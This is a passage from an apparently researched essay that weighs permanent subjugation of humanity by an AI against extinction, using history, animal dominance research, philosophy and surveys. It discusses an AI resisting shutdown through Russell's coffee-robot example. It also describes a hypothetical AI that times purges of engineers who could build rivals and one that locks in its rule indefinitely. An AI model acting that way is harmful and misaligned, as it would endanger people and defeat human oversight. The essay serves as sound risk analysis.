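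On the northwest coast of North America, people kept slaves for life, but owners sometimes killed them to display their wealth. Patterson argues that fishing there produced so much food that slaves mattered mainly for their owners' honour and power. Chiefs competed at potlatches, ceremonial feasts at which a host gave away or destroyed his wealth. At the high point, hosts killed, freed or gave away slaves, and Patterson writes that the killing often reached "frightful proportions", especially among the Tlingit. He quotes a nineteenth-century observer who thought that a master who killed a dozen slaves was merely showing his wealth and power.

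In *Aboriginal Slavery on the Northwest Coast of North America* (1997), the anthropologist Leland Donald disputes the view that these slaves did little useful work and argues that their labour was important to the economy. If he is right, the killings may have impressed the guests because slaves were valuable, and freeing a slave could have made the same impression. An AI that could make as many subordinates as it wanted would not impress others much by destroying a few, so it would lack this reason to kill them.

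Roman generals had a reason to keep their most famous prisoners alive until they could parade them through Rome in a triumph. Julius Caesar held the Gallic leader Vercingetorix for about six years, led him through the streets in 46 BC and then had him killed. The Numidian king Jugurtha died in prison soon after appearing in a triumph in 104 BC. But Perseus, the last king of Macedon, lived on in custody after being paraded, and Caesar spared the Egyptian princess Arsinoe after parading her. In *The Roman Triumph* (2007), Mary Beard doubts that generals regularly executed their leading captives, because ancient writers record few definite cases.

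The Romans also needed only a small sample of the defeated for a triumph. The Jewish historian Josephus writes that they took 97,000 prisoners in the war that destroyed Jerusalem in AD 70, and that their commander, Titus, picked 700 tall and handsome men to march in his triumph. Ancient figures are often unreliable, but if these are right, fewer than one prisoner in a hundred was in the parade. The Romans sold many of the others or sent them to die in public games. Octavian probably wanted to parade Cleopatra alive, but she killed herself first, so he had an image of her carried through Rome in his triumph instead.

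The most encouraging human evidence comes from societies in which a man gained rank by having many living followers. Patterson writes that ambitious men in traditional African societies competed for prestige by acquiring dependents, mainly through kinship and marriage but also by buying or capturing slaves. In many groups, prestige was the only reason to have slaves. The Mende of West Africa, who also used slaves for work, treated them so well that outsiders had trouble telling them from free people. They still required a slave to bow and cringe when greeting his master, and never gave old slaves the respect they gave other old people. Men who sought prestige through dependents resemble an AI that wants as many subordinates as possible, and they had a strong reason to keep their slaves alive.

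But most people who gained honour from captives did so by displaying them to their equals. The Tupinambá warrior wanted the admiration of his village, the chief wanted to impress rival chiefs, and the general wanted glory among Romans. Patterson borrows the anthropologist Julian Pitt-Rivers's account of honour, in which a person feels honour, claims it and then receives it from others. Recognition from equals may explain why masters suffered less than Kojève expected from the worthlessness of a slave's recognition. Roman masters admired Greek culture but denied that their Greek slaves had any honour, and they could get recognition from other Romans instead.

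An AI that had defeated every rival would have no equals to impress, so it could not use humans as trophies. It might still keep them because it valued their deference itself, or wanted an audience. If several AIs shared power, they might compete over who ruled the most humans, as African leaders competed over dependents, or compete as potlatch hosts did.

### Which animals tolerate the losers

Chimpanzees are a useful comparison because they care about rank and also kill each other. In *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies than human impacts* (2014), Michael Wilson and colleagues combined five decades of records from 18 chimpanzee communities and four bonobo communities. They tested whether chimpanzees kill because people have disturbed them, for example by feeding them, or because killing benefits the killers. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees. Observers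 saw 58 of these and inferred or suspected the others from evidence such as wounds and disappearances. Communities with more males and denser populations had more killings, whereas measures of human disturbance did not explain the differences. The researchers found one suspected killing among the bonobos.

About two-thirds of the chimpanzees' killings were attacks on another community. The attackers typically outnumbered the victim by about eight to one, so they ran little risk. Killing neighbours can also win land. John Mitani and colleagues reported in *Lethal intergroup aggression leads to territorial expansion in wild chimpanzees* (2010) that a community at Ngogo in Uganda expanded its territory by about 22% into an area where its males had killed many of their neighbours.

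A male who loses a fight for rank within his community usually submits and stays. The winner may need him as an ally against other males or to help defend the border. The loser is still at some risk, since about a third of the killings took place within a community, though some of those victims were infants.

Chimpanzees kill defeated neighbours or drive them away, though they could in principle keep them as subordinates. They care about rank among members of their own community. An AI that seeks rank might likewise care only about its standing among other AIs, and kill humans or drive them away, as the male chimpanzees at Ngogo did to their neighbours.

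In a meerkat group, one dominant female has most of the pups, and subordinates help to guard and feed them. Despite this help, when she is pregnant she often drives out other females who might breed. *Stress and the suppression of subordinate reproduction in cooperatively breeding meerkats* (Andrew Young and colleagues, 2006) found that the evicted females had higher stress hormone levels, conceived less often and lost more pregnancies. Many returned to the group after the dominant female had given birth. Dominant females also kill the pups of subordinates, and a pregnant subordinate may kill the dominant female's pups.

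An experiment suggests that dominant female meerkats evict subordinates in response to competition from the subordinates' pups. In *Suppressing subordinate reproduction provides benefits to dominants in cooperative societies of meerkats* (2014), Matthew Bell and colleagues describe giving contraceptive injections to subordinate females in some wild groups. The dominant females in these groups evicted fewer subordinates and gained more weight than those in untreated groups.

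Sandra Vehrencamp (1983) modelled when a dominant animal gains by tolerating a subordinate, in *A model for the evolution of despotic versus egalitarian societies*. In the simplest case, the two animals are unrelated. Let *D* be the number of young the dominant could raise alone, *x* the number the subordinate could raise if it left, and *G* the number they would raise as a group. The subordinate will stay only if the dominant lets it have at least *x* young of its own. The dominant then has *G* − *x* young, and gains by keeping the subordinate when

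G − x > D

Suppose a dominant animal could raise ten young alone and a subordinate could raise three. If they could raise fourteen together, the dominant would have eleven after letting the subordinate have three, so it should let the subordinate stay. If they could raise only twelve together, the dominant would be left with nine and would do better alone. Natural selection can favour animals that behave this way, even though they don't do the calculations.

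Some animals tolerate subordinates that don't benefit them. Clown anemonefish live in small groups in which only the two largest fish breed. Peter Buston removed the non-breeders from some groups and found that the breeders did no better or worse without them (*Does the presence of non-breeders enhance the fitness of breeders?*, 2004). The non-breeders wait for a breeding place to open up, and limit their growth so they don't threaten the fish that outrank them. This is close to how humans would live under an AI that didn't need them. But the breeders also have little to gain by driving the smaller fish out, and we don't know whether they enjoy their dominance.

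### Subordinates who could replace the ruler

Human rulers often treat powerful subordinates worse than weak ones. Under the Ottoman Empire's custom of royal fratricide, a new sultan could have his brothers killed to keep them from competing for the throne. When Mehmed III became sultan in 1595, he had nineteen of his brothers strangled. Most subjects had nothing to fear from this custom because they had no claim to rule. In the seventeenth century, the dynasty increasingly confined its princes to the palace instead, which also kept spare heirs alive.

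Modern dictators have a similar problem with the people who helped them win power. In *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, Edward Goldring and Austin Matthews (2023) studied individual elites in 16 authoritarian regimes between 1922 and 2020. They found that dictators were more likely to purge first-generation elites, who had been there from the start and had their own connections, and tended to imprison them rather than execute them. Goldring and Matthews' explanation is that executing them could provoke retaliation from other elites, while those merely dismissed or exiled could still cause trouble.

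In *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, Jun Koga Sudduth (2017) argues that a dictator waits to purge rivals until they are temporarily too weak to overthrow him. He may not purge them when he feels most threatened, because they might strike first. In her data, purges are more likely soon after a dictator has seized power in a coup, when she thinks rivals find it hardest to organise another one.

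If an AI followed the same logic, it might leave alone the engineers who could build a rival until it had won, and then remove them immediately. Other people's anger would have less influence on whether it imprisoned or killed them than it has on a dictator's choice, since the survivors would have little power to retaliate. People without technical knowledge would be in less danger, unless the AI thought anyone could acquire it. Other AIs would probably be in more danger than any human.

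### An AI that needs no workers and fears no rivals

Most of the reasons human rulers have to spare people would not apply to an AI with enough robots. It would not need farmers, taxpayers, soldiers or allies, so the survival of conquered workers and the low death tolls of coups are weak evidence of what it would do. These precedents are more relevant to the period before the robots are ready, when an indifferent AI would also need people.

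An AI that was certain of its position would also lack many of the reasons that humans and animals have to kill. The Athenians at Melos may have feared that the men would rebel, Mehmed III feared his brothers, and a dominant meerkat has to worry about rival pups. But the AI would be unwise to assume too early that it was safe, and humans might not survive until it was sure.

We can adapt the model of toleration to this case. Humans who can't leave or resist have no bargaining power, so the AI doesn't have to offer them anything to make them stay, and *x* is 0. They also produce nothing that the AI couldn't produce without them. Whether the AI keeps them then depends only on the resources this takes, which Greenblatt thinks are tiny, and how much it values ranking above them. Captors have sometimes fed captives for years mainly for honour. But the AI would have to value ranking above humans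 who are still alive, and several of these captors got much of their honour from the capture, the parade or the killing.

The captors also differed in how many people they wanted, and AIs that seek rank might too. Titus filled his parade with a small fraction of his prisoners, while African leaders kept gaining prestige with each new dependent.

Human conquerors have also left survivors for reasons unrelated to rank. Their armies got tired, their victims hid or fled, and some soldiers felt pity or married into the defeated population. An AI might never tire, lose track of anyone, or feel pity. Conquerors rarely killed everyone they defeated, but this is therefore only weak evidence that an AI would leave survivors. Human rulers have always needed other people, so we can't learn from history how many would have kept their subjects alive if they hadn't needed them.

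## How bad permanent subjugation would be compared with extinction

Whether people would be better off subjugated than dead depends on how the AI treated them, which could vary widely. Suppose an AI rules a camp, a town and a temple. In the camp, it beats anyone who bows too slowly and punishes their relatives. In the town, it provides food, medicine and football and forbids only computers, travel and politics, so most people are happy and rarely think about the AI. In the temple, it has altered people's brains so that they love being subordinate to it and would refuse to leave.

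We could judge lives under permanent subjugation by how they feel, by what people would have chosen before the takeover, or by whether anyone has the power to interfere in them at will.

| Place | How life feels | Whether people would have chosen it over death | Whether the AI has arbitrary power over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camp | Miserable | Many probably would not | Yes |
| Town | Good | Most probably would | Yes |
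| Temple | Blissful | Some would, but others would see the change as death | Yes, even over what they want |

The middle column is guesswork. If only feelings matter, the temple is the best of these places and far better than extinction. But many people would rather live in the town, and Greenblatt would count the people in the temple as dead.

### Contented subjects

The philosopher Philip Pettit developed the test of arbitrary power in *Republicanism* (1997). He thinks a person is free only if nobody can interfere with their choices at will, and he calls this freedom non-domination. A slave with a kind master may never be given an order, but the master could start giving them at any time, so the slave has to keep him pleased. Pettit concludes that the slave is unfree, however contented he may be.

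Pettit later defended this by building on an argument of Isaiah Berlin's. Berlin pointed out that a prisoner can't free himself by ceasing to want to leave, since anyone could then become free by wanting less. Pettit adds that the prisoner can't free himself by charming the jailer into unlocking the door either, because the door still opens only when the jailer pleases.

Matthew Kramer objects in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003) with the example of a gentle giant who could enslave a village but finds domination repellent and goes to live alone in a cave. Kramer thinks the villagers are still free because there is almost no chance that the giant will interfere with them. An indifferent AI that spared people and left them alone would resemble the giant. If Pettit is right, it would dominate them anyway, so this loss of freedom would count against disempowered survival as much as against subjugation.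 If Kramer is right, people could be free under the indifferent AI but not under one with a rank motive, which would have to interfere whenever they came close to being its equals.

Pettit's test compares ways of living and doesn't show whether a dominated life is better than no life. Few people would call the dead free just because they have no master.

The townspeople's happiness might also be misleading, because people get used to what they can't change. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster compares them to the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He calls such wants adaptive preferences, and asks why we should judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants if they want little only because they have few options. He makes an exception for people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can get.

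The economist Amartya Sen illustrated the problem with a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a severe famine. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. Sen doubted that the widows, who were among the most deprived people in India, were really so much healthier, and thought they had learned to expect very little.

Sen's widows seem to have been contented with poor health, but in the town the AI has given people good health, so the residents' contentment could hide only the loss of freedoms they no longer miss. Someone who judges lives by how they feel to the people living them will reply that this isn't a loss, because nobody in the town feels it, while someone who agrees with Pettit will think the residents have lost something important whether they miss it or not.

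The temple is harder to defend because the AI itself changed people's wants without giving them a say. But this objection weakens over time. A child born in the temple never had other wants for the AI to override, so we can't ask what she would have chosen beforehand. We could still object that the AI made her to serve its own purposes, though her life might be very happy.

### What low rank does to monkeys and civil servants

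Research on low social rank gives some idea of how subjects might fare if the AI didn't alter them. *Social status alters immune regulation and response to infection in macaques* (Snyder-Mackler et al., 2016) describes an experiment that changed the rank of 45 captive female rhesus macaques. The researchers formed nine groups of five by adding one monkey at a time, because females who join a group earlier usually rank higher. After a year they rearranged the groups, which gave many monkeys a new rank, and followed them for another year.

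Low-ranking female monkeys suffered more harassment and received less grooming. Their immune systems also worked differently, even though all the monkeys had similar access to food and care. In natural killer cells, which destroy infected cells, the activity of 1,676 genes varied with rank, and low rank was associated with signs of inflammation. When the researchers exposed blood samples to a substance found in bacteria, samples from low-ranking females reacted more strongly.

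These effects mostly followed a monkey's current rank. In natural killer cells, about 80% of the genes that responded to rank did so in the same direction in both years, although the monkeys had changed ranks. Some effects may last longer. *Adaptive immune responses to vaccination reflect social status at first exposure* reports a newer experiment with 47 females, in which the response to a vaccine depended on a monkey's rank when she first encountered it.

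Snyder-Mackler and colleagues also tested whether harassment or a lack of grooming was responsible for the effect of rank. In natural killer cells, grooming helped explain the effect for a third of the genes involved, and harassment for only 8%. If people are similar, an AI that let its subjects comfort each other would harm them less than one that kept them apart.

The experiment measured immune function, so it doesn't show how the monkeys felt. Levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, might be a better guide, but they don't always differ by rank. *Effects of Lifelong Low Social Status on Inflammatory Markers* reports on 27 female macaques followed from infancy to age nine or ten. Their rank had no significant effect on normal cortisol levels.

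The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky reviewed this research in *The Influence of Social Hierarchy on Primate Health* (2005) and concluded that low rank is most stressful when dominant animals often harass subordinates who can't avoid them and have little social support. High rank can be more stressful when dominant animals must keep fighting to defend their position. According to *The epigenetic impacts of social stress*, a male primate with a secure position may need little more than eye contact to threaten his subordinates, who usually show more signs of stress than he does. An AI that had won completely would be as secure as a ruler can be, so its subjects would be more likely than the AI to suffer from its rule.

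But Sapolsky had also seen that low rank can be fairly comfortable. In the 1980s, tuberculosis killed the most aggressive males in a troop of baboons he was studying in Kenya. The remaining males were gentler, and males who later joined the troop adopted their habits. There was still a hierarchy, but the low-ranking males didn't show the usual signs of stress.

The best-known human evidence comes from the Whitehall studies of British civil servants. In the first, Michael Marmot and colleagues (1978) followed 17,530 men for seven and a half years. Men in the lowest grade, such as messengers, were 3.6 times as likely to die of coronary heart disease as men in the highest. They also smoked more and had higher blood pressure, but a strong difference remained after the researchers allowed for this. In the second, which began in the 1980s with 10,308 men and women, Marmot and colleagues (1997)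 found that low control over one's work explained more of the difference in heart disease between grades than any other factor they examined. Neither study was an experiment, and poor health may have kept some people from getting promoted.

Low rank among the macaques or in Whitehall was far milder than permanent, total domination would be. The macaques kept the same rank for about a year, and no monkey could read a subordinate's thoughts or decide whether she ate. A messenger in Whitehall could go home, vote, change jobs and retire.

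These studies also measure rank among neighbours, whereas an AI might rank equally far above everyone. Many religious people believe that a being immeasurably greater than them rules the world, and they don't seem to suffer for it, though they usually believe that this being is good. People in the town might come to see the AI similarly, but in the camp it would resemble a dominant monkey that nobody could escape.

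### Lives that people call worse than death

Health economists ask people to compare states of ill health with death. On their scale, a year in full health counts as 1 and being dead as 0, so a state worse than death has a negative value. Paul Dolan (1997) used interviews with about 3,000 people in Britain to value a large set of states. The worst state, which combined extreme pain, extreme anxiety or depression, and being stuck in bed and unable to wash or dress, had a value of −0.594.

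A healthy person who died would lose 1 for each year they would otherwise have lived, and one who fell into this state would lose

1 − (−0.594) = 1.594

If life in the camp were about as bad, and we counted only the people now alive, subjugation would be about 1.6 times as bad as extinction. The exact figure depends partly on Dolan's convention of rescaling the negative answers so that none could fall below −1.

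People think most kinds of ill health are better than death. *Does context matter?* used a questionnaire that describes health by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and mood. Each has five levels, which gives 3,125 possible states. The answers implied that 15.5% of these states were worse than death in Australia, 12.2% in the UK and 5.3% in Ireland. When people imagined having only three months to live and little support, the shares rose to 32.5%, 24.6% and 14.7%. How bad a state seems therefore depends on the help people expect as well as on its symptoms.

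Seriously ill people often say they would find dependence on others intolerable. In *States worse than death among hospitalized patients with serious illnesses*, Rubin, Buehler and Halpern (2016) asked 180 patients in Philadelphia to compare various conditions with death. HealthExec's *Survey asks seriously ill patients* reports that the share who rated a condition as the same as death or worse was 68.9% for incontinence, 67.2% for needing a breathing tube to live, and 53.9% for needing round-the-clock care. More than 70% thought living in a wheelchair was somewhat or much better than death.

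In CHIBE's *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, Rubin warns against taking these answers literally. Most of the patients were imagining conditions they didn't have. People who imagine a loss tend to focus on it and forget what would still be good, and they often adapt to things they expected to find unbearable. The same caution applies to people who say they would rather die than live under an AI. It applies less to the camp, because the AI could keep changing its punishments so that nobody got used to them.

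The reasons people give for preferring death also matter. In *It Is Better For Me To Die Than To Be Disgraced*, Essel, Akweongo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 28 people in Ghana, whose reasons for preferring death included sparing themselves and their families the expense of their illness. An AI could easily provide for its subjects, so they wouldn't have this reason. But disgrace, which is in the study's title, would be harder to avoid, since an AI that wanted people beneath it might also want them to feel inferior.

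### How people judge extinction

People disagree about why extinction would be bad, and this affects how they compare it with subjugation. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He himself thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only extinction would destroy humanity's whole future.

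Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with a catastrophe that kills 80% of people instead of 99%. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, the 80% catastrophe and extinction. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% of people dying or the one between 80% and 100%. The table shows how many chose the second, which means they found extinction uniquely bad.

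| Version of the question | British participants | US participants |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe leaves people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| The question points out the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity goes on to a utopia unless it dies out | 77% | 67% |

Most people seem to think first of the victims. Fewer people judged extinction uniquely bad when the catastrophe killed people than when it only left them childless, although this difference was not statistically significant in the US. By this reasoning, an AI that enslaved everyone but kept them content would do much less harm than one that killed them.

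But most people found extinction uniquely bad when it would deprive humanity of a utopia. None of these versions described a future in which the survivors were slaves. Judging by the utopia result, people would presumably find extinction less bad if the alternative were that wretched. In an earlier survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues also found that people who expected a better future tended to judge extinction more harshly.

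Some people don't think extinction would be bad. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that about 69% of US participants and 70% of Chinese participants thought it would be bad if humans died out in the next 100 years. Another 25% and 21% thought it would be neither good nor bad, and the rest thought it would be good. Participants agreed most strongly that extinction would be bad because it would destroy all human progress, fail future generations and cause pain to the dying. Subjugation could avoid that pain, but would probably also stop much of the progress.

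No survey appears to have asked people to choose between extinction and subjugation by an AI. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 US voters and 120 AI experts to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 risks, including an AI dystopia, but did not ask them which outcome they would prefer.

The closest thing to a forced choice between subjugation and extinction comes from the Cold War. Time reported on a British Gallup poll during the Berlin crisis of 1961 that asked, "Would you rather be Red than dead?" In that poll, 31% chose communist rule, 21% chose nuclear war and 48% refused to answer. Only 3% thought they had a good chance of surviving an all-out nuclear war, so many of those who chose war must have expected to die. Cold War Civil Defense's *Better Dead Than Red* states that 82% of Americans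 preferred nuclear war to communism in a 1961 poll, but doesn't name the pollster.

People answering the British question could imagine that communist rule would change or end, as it did in Eastern Europe in 1989. They might also have expected people in other countries to survive a war. Neither hope would apply to a choice between human extinction and permanent subjugation.

### Whether subjects could choose to die

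If people in the camp could die painlessly whenever they wanted, those who stayed alive would apparently prefer life there to death. This would limit how bad the camp could be, but only weakly, because people fear death, don't want to abandon their families and may keep hoping for rescue. Children would also suffer before they were old enough to choose.

An AI that wanted as many subordinates as possible would count every suicide as a loss. It could make life pleasant enough that few people wanted to die, or it could prevent people from killing themselves. Human captors have often done the latter. Because captives on slave ships were worth money only if they arrived alive, crews hung nets around the ships to keep them from jumping overboard and force-fed those who refused to eat, as the historian Marcus Rediker describes in *The Slave Ship* (2007).

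A slave trader could not prevent every suicide, and death eventually freed every slave. An AI with good enough medicine might be able to stop its subjects from dying at all. It would have the most reason to do so if it specifically wanted to outrank its makers. An AI that only wanted to outrank a large share of all agents might let anyone die who wanted to, as long as enough people remained.

### How long an AI could rule

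Human tyrannies end when the ruler dies, his officials turn against him, his subjects revolt or an enemy invades. The Spartans ruled the people of neighbouring Messenia as helots, a class of serfs, for around three centuries. The Messenians' revolts failed, but they became free in about 369 BC, after a Theban army invaded Spartan territory. No invasion could have freed them if Sparta had killed all their ancestors.

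An AI could rule without these weaknesses. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence would make it possible to preserve a set of goals exactly and to build institutions that pursued them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Computers can store goals in many places, compare the copies and correct any errors. AIs with the same goals could also do the work of soldiers and officials, so the ruler would have no human subordinates who might defect.

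Finnveden and colleagues argue that this is technically possible but don't claim it will happen. A regime could still fall to a large enough natural disaster or to an alien civilisation. Holden Karnofsky also thinks advanced AI could lead to societies that last for billions of years, but he calls his own treatment of the idea "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"*, on his blog Cold Takes.

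Even a small chance of collapse adds up over time. If a regime has a probability *h* of ending each year, the chance that it lasts *T* years is

(1 − h)ᵀ

If a regime has a 1% chance of ending each year, its chance of lasting a thousand years is about one in 23,000. If the yearly chance is one in a million, the regime will almost certainly last a thousand years and has a 37% chance of lasting a million. The argument that subjugation would be permanent therefore depends on whether an AI could keep the yearly chance extremely low while keeping alive people who might want to overthrow it.

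The end of the AI's rule might not free anyone. If the AI's goals changed, it might become kinder, but it might also become crueller or lose interest in people. Another AI might conquer it and kill its subjects. Subjugation leaves people a chance of freedom only if they survive whatever ends it.

### The value of a chance to escape

Extinction is certainly permanent, but subjugation might not be. This is a strong reason to prefer subjugation even if life under the AI would be terrible, because humanity's future after an escape could be very long. Schubert and colleagues quote Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that humanity's future could contain at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length.

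Suppose the AI keeps eight billion people in the camp and each lives 80 years, so that a hundred million are born each year. In a thousand years, about 108 billion people will have lived there, almost as many as demographers think have ever been born. Suppose also that the AI's rule then ends, with probability *e* that people become free and go on to the future Bostrom describes, and that otherwise they die out. If each miserable life counts as −1 and each free life as +1, subjugation is better than extinction when

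e × 10¹⁶ > 1.08 × 10¹¹

This holds if the chance of becoming free is greater than about one in 93,000. If the camp lasts a million years, about 10¹⁴ people will have suffered there, and the chance has to be at least 1%. If it lasts a hundred million years, the number of people who have suffered will equal the number who could later live in freedom, so even a certain escape would only balance the suffering.

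Someone who gives priority to preventing suffering would reject this way of adding up lives, because a person who spends their whole life in the camp gains nothing from the happiness of strangers born thousands of years later. But the calculation may overstate how bad subjugation would be, because it assumes that every subject is miserable. In the town, people would have good lives while they waited, so a later escape would have no suffering to make up for.

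### Whether subjugation loses the future too

The strongest argument against treating subjugation as the lesser evil is that it could cause most of the loss that makes extinction so bad. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He includes both extinction and unrecoverable dystopias, in which civilisation survives but can never become much better. Even a dystopia that eventually ended would count if it left people with almost no chance of achieving everything they might have achieved before. Ord would call it a dark age if they could still do so.

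People who care mainly about the long-term future will therefore see much less difference between the town and extinction than people who care mainly about those now alive. People alive today would be far better off in the town than dead, but if their descendants can never govern themselves, settle other planets on their own terms or surpass the AI, most of the future Ord hopes for is lost either way. Schubert and colleagues report that people who work on reducing existential risk consistently find extinction uniquely bad, so they should be especially reluctant to take much consolation in survival under an AI.

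How much of the future's value subjugation destroys depends on what would have made the future good. At a hundred million births a year, 10¹⁶ people would have lived in the town after a hundred million years, as many as in Bostrom's estimate. If they were as happy as free people would have been, someone who values only happiness would think nothing had been lost, and might even prefer the temple. Most people would probably take this as evidence that a good future needs more than happiness, such as self-government, discovery or an accurate understanding of one's own situation. If so, the town would lose much of the future's value, and the temple perhaps nearly all of it. The camp would be worse than an empty world on almost any view, unless people escaped.

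The argument also assumes that a free humanity would have made good use of its future. In *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog worries more about the moral mistakes that survivors might make than about extinction. Nearly every past society committed atrocities that it failed to recognise, and people today keep tens of billions of animals on factory farms. Free humans with advanced technology might treat vast numbers of conscious digital minds just as badly. If so, extinction and subjugation would both be smaller losses than Ord supposes, and the comparison would depend more on how the AI treated its subjects.

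## How likely an AI is to want rank for its own sake

An AI would have little lasting reason to run the camp, the town or the temple unless it wanted people beneath it. Several well-known scientists think AIs have no reason to want this.

### Intelligence and the drive to dominate

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence no more creates a desire to dominate than horns do. They described intelligence as the ability to learn things and use them in pursuit of a goal, and said that this ability doesn't supply the goal. In their view, people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in human evolution. Our ancestors were often violent primates, and intelligence helped them rise in their groups and leave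 more offspring. Natural selection did not shape AI systems, so LeCun and Zador saw no reason for them to have a survival instinct or to want to take over the world.

Asian elephants illustrate their point. Females live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. In 2023 LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, returned to the argument on Twitter. He wrote that chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have a drive to dominate, while orangutans are very clever but lack it because they aren't a social species. He added that politicians often have advisers who are smarter than they are and don't want their jobs, and he expects engineers to design AIs like these advisers.

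The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He thinks people who expect a clever machine to enslave its makers confuse intelligence with motivation. Human intelligence came from natural selection, which is competitive, but he sees no law that turns intelligent agents into conquerors. He gives women as an example of intelligent beings who evolved without the urge to conquer.

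These arguments make it unlikely that an AI would want rank just because it became more intelligent. People also differ greatly in how much they care about status, and unambitious people can be brilliant engineers, so a company could make an AI capable without giving it a rank motive. But developers can also reward winning, as natural selection can, when they keep the versions of a system that score best, and Macé and colleagues' worry about training that rewards only first place applies to machines that never evolved. It is also harder to build an AI like LeCun's adviser than to hire such a person, because an employer can get to know a candidate over many years, whereas nobody has a reliable way to check what a trained AI ultimately wants.

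### Taking over without wanting to rule

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard textbook on AI, answered LeCun and Zador in a public discussion on Facebook soon after their article appeared. He asked them to imagine a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Suppose that a person nearby has a probability *p* of switching the robot off before it gets the coffee, and that the robot has a button that would disable the person first. If fetching the coffee counts as 1 and failing counts as 0, its expected reward is

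1 − p if it leaves the person alone

1 if it presses the button

The robot does better by pressing the button however small *p* is. Like Omohundro's chess machine, it needs no survival instinct to do so, because, as Russell points out in *Human Compatible* (2019), it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

LeCun replied that engineers would have to be extremely stupid to give a powerful machine such a goal without adding safeguards. If the robot received a penalty of *c* for disabling a person, it would press the button only when *p* was greater than *c*, so a large enough penalty would protect the person. But the penalty would have to cover every way the robot could stop the person from interfering, including ones the engineers hadn't thought of. Russell doubts that they could manage this. He argues in his book that if a machine is intelligent enough and has a reason to do something, people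 will generally be unable to write a rule that stops it.

LeCun and Russell disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe, but LeCun can be right that AIs won't enjoy ruling while Russell is right that they might seize power anyway. In Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee stops a person from switching it off, because it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were off. The robot has no interest in making the person submit, and would be equally satisfied if the person had fallen asleep. If an AI did take over, it would more likely be indifferent to people than want to dominate them.

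LeCun, Zador and Pinker offered their argument as reassurance, and it does give a reason to think permanent subjugation is less likely. But if an AI took over anyway, one that didn't want rank would have one less possible reason to keep people alive.

### Copying human drives

Programmers who imitated the human brain might copy its drive to dominate, and Steven Byrnes has considered which human drives they should include. In his theory, a brain circuit that he links to both compassion and spite produces several kinds of reward. *Social drives 1* sorts these rewards by whether we regard the other person as a friend or an enemy, and by whether that person is thinking about us.

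| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about us |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | **Sympathy Reward**: we enjoy our friend's pleasure and dislike their suffering. | **Approval Reward**: we enjoy our friend's good opinion and dislike their contempt. |
| Enemy | **Schadenfreude Reward**: we enjoy our enemy's suffering and dislike their pleasure. | **Provocation Reward**: we enjoy making our enemy angry with us, so we pick fights. |

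In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes proposes keeping the two rewards in the top row and leaving out the two in the bottom row. Programmers could do this by fixing the AI's friend-or-enemy setting so that it treated everyone as a friend. He isn't worried that an AI without spite would let bullies have their way, because it could oppose them out of sympathy for their victims. He also names status-seeking, along with teenage angst and bloodlust, among the human traits we probably don't want in an AI.

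Leaving out the bottom row would remove an obvious source of cruelty, which fits Yudkowsky's advice to stay far from designs that could produce fates worse than death. But it would leave the desire for status, which Byrnes thinks grows out of Approval Reward. He can't drop Approval Reward too, because an AI with only Sympathy Reward would want people to feel as much pleasure as possible, and might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. He hopes Approval Reward would prevent this by making the AI proud to follow norms and respect what people want. However, the same drive could make the AI crave admiration, with the results his imaginary pessimist describes.

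In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes proposes that people have one innate drive to feel liked or admired and a separate one to feel feared, which correspond roughly to prestige and dominance. He sees no use for the drive to feel feared in making AI safe, so programmers who followed his advice would leave it out. If they then failed to control Approval Reward, they would be more likely to get an AI that wanted to be admired than one that wanted to be feared.

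Byrnes doesn't believe people have an innate drive to lead or to have status as such. He uses a cliff to explain the difference between innate and learned motives. People stay back from the edge partly because they have learned that a fall would hurt them, and partly because they evolved a fear of heights. Other habits have only one of these causes. People avoid playing with loaded guns because they have learned what guns do, but they avoid large harmless spiders because of an innate fear.

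Learning alone could give people plenty of reasons to lead, since whoever leads can choose the restaurant, the topic of conversation and much else. People may also want to lead because they know more than the others. A tour guide, for example, may insist on choosing the route because she knows the pretty river might be full of piranhas. An AI could take charge of humanity for either reason without caring about its rank, and in the second case it might sincerely believe it was protecting people from danger.

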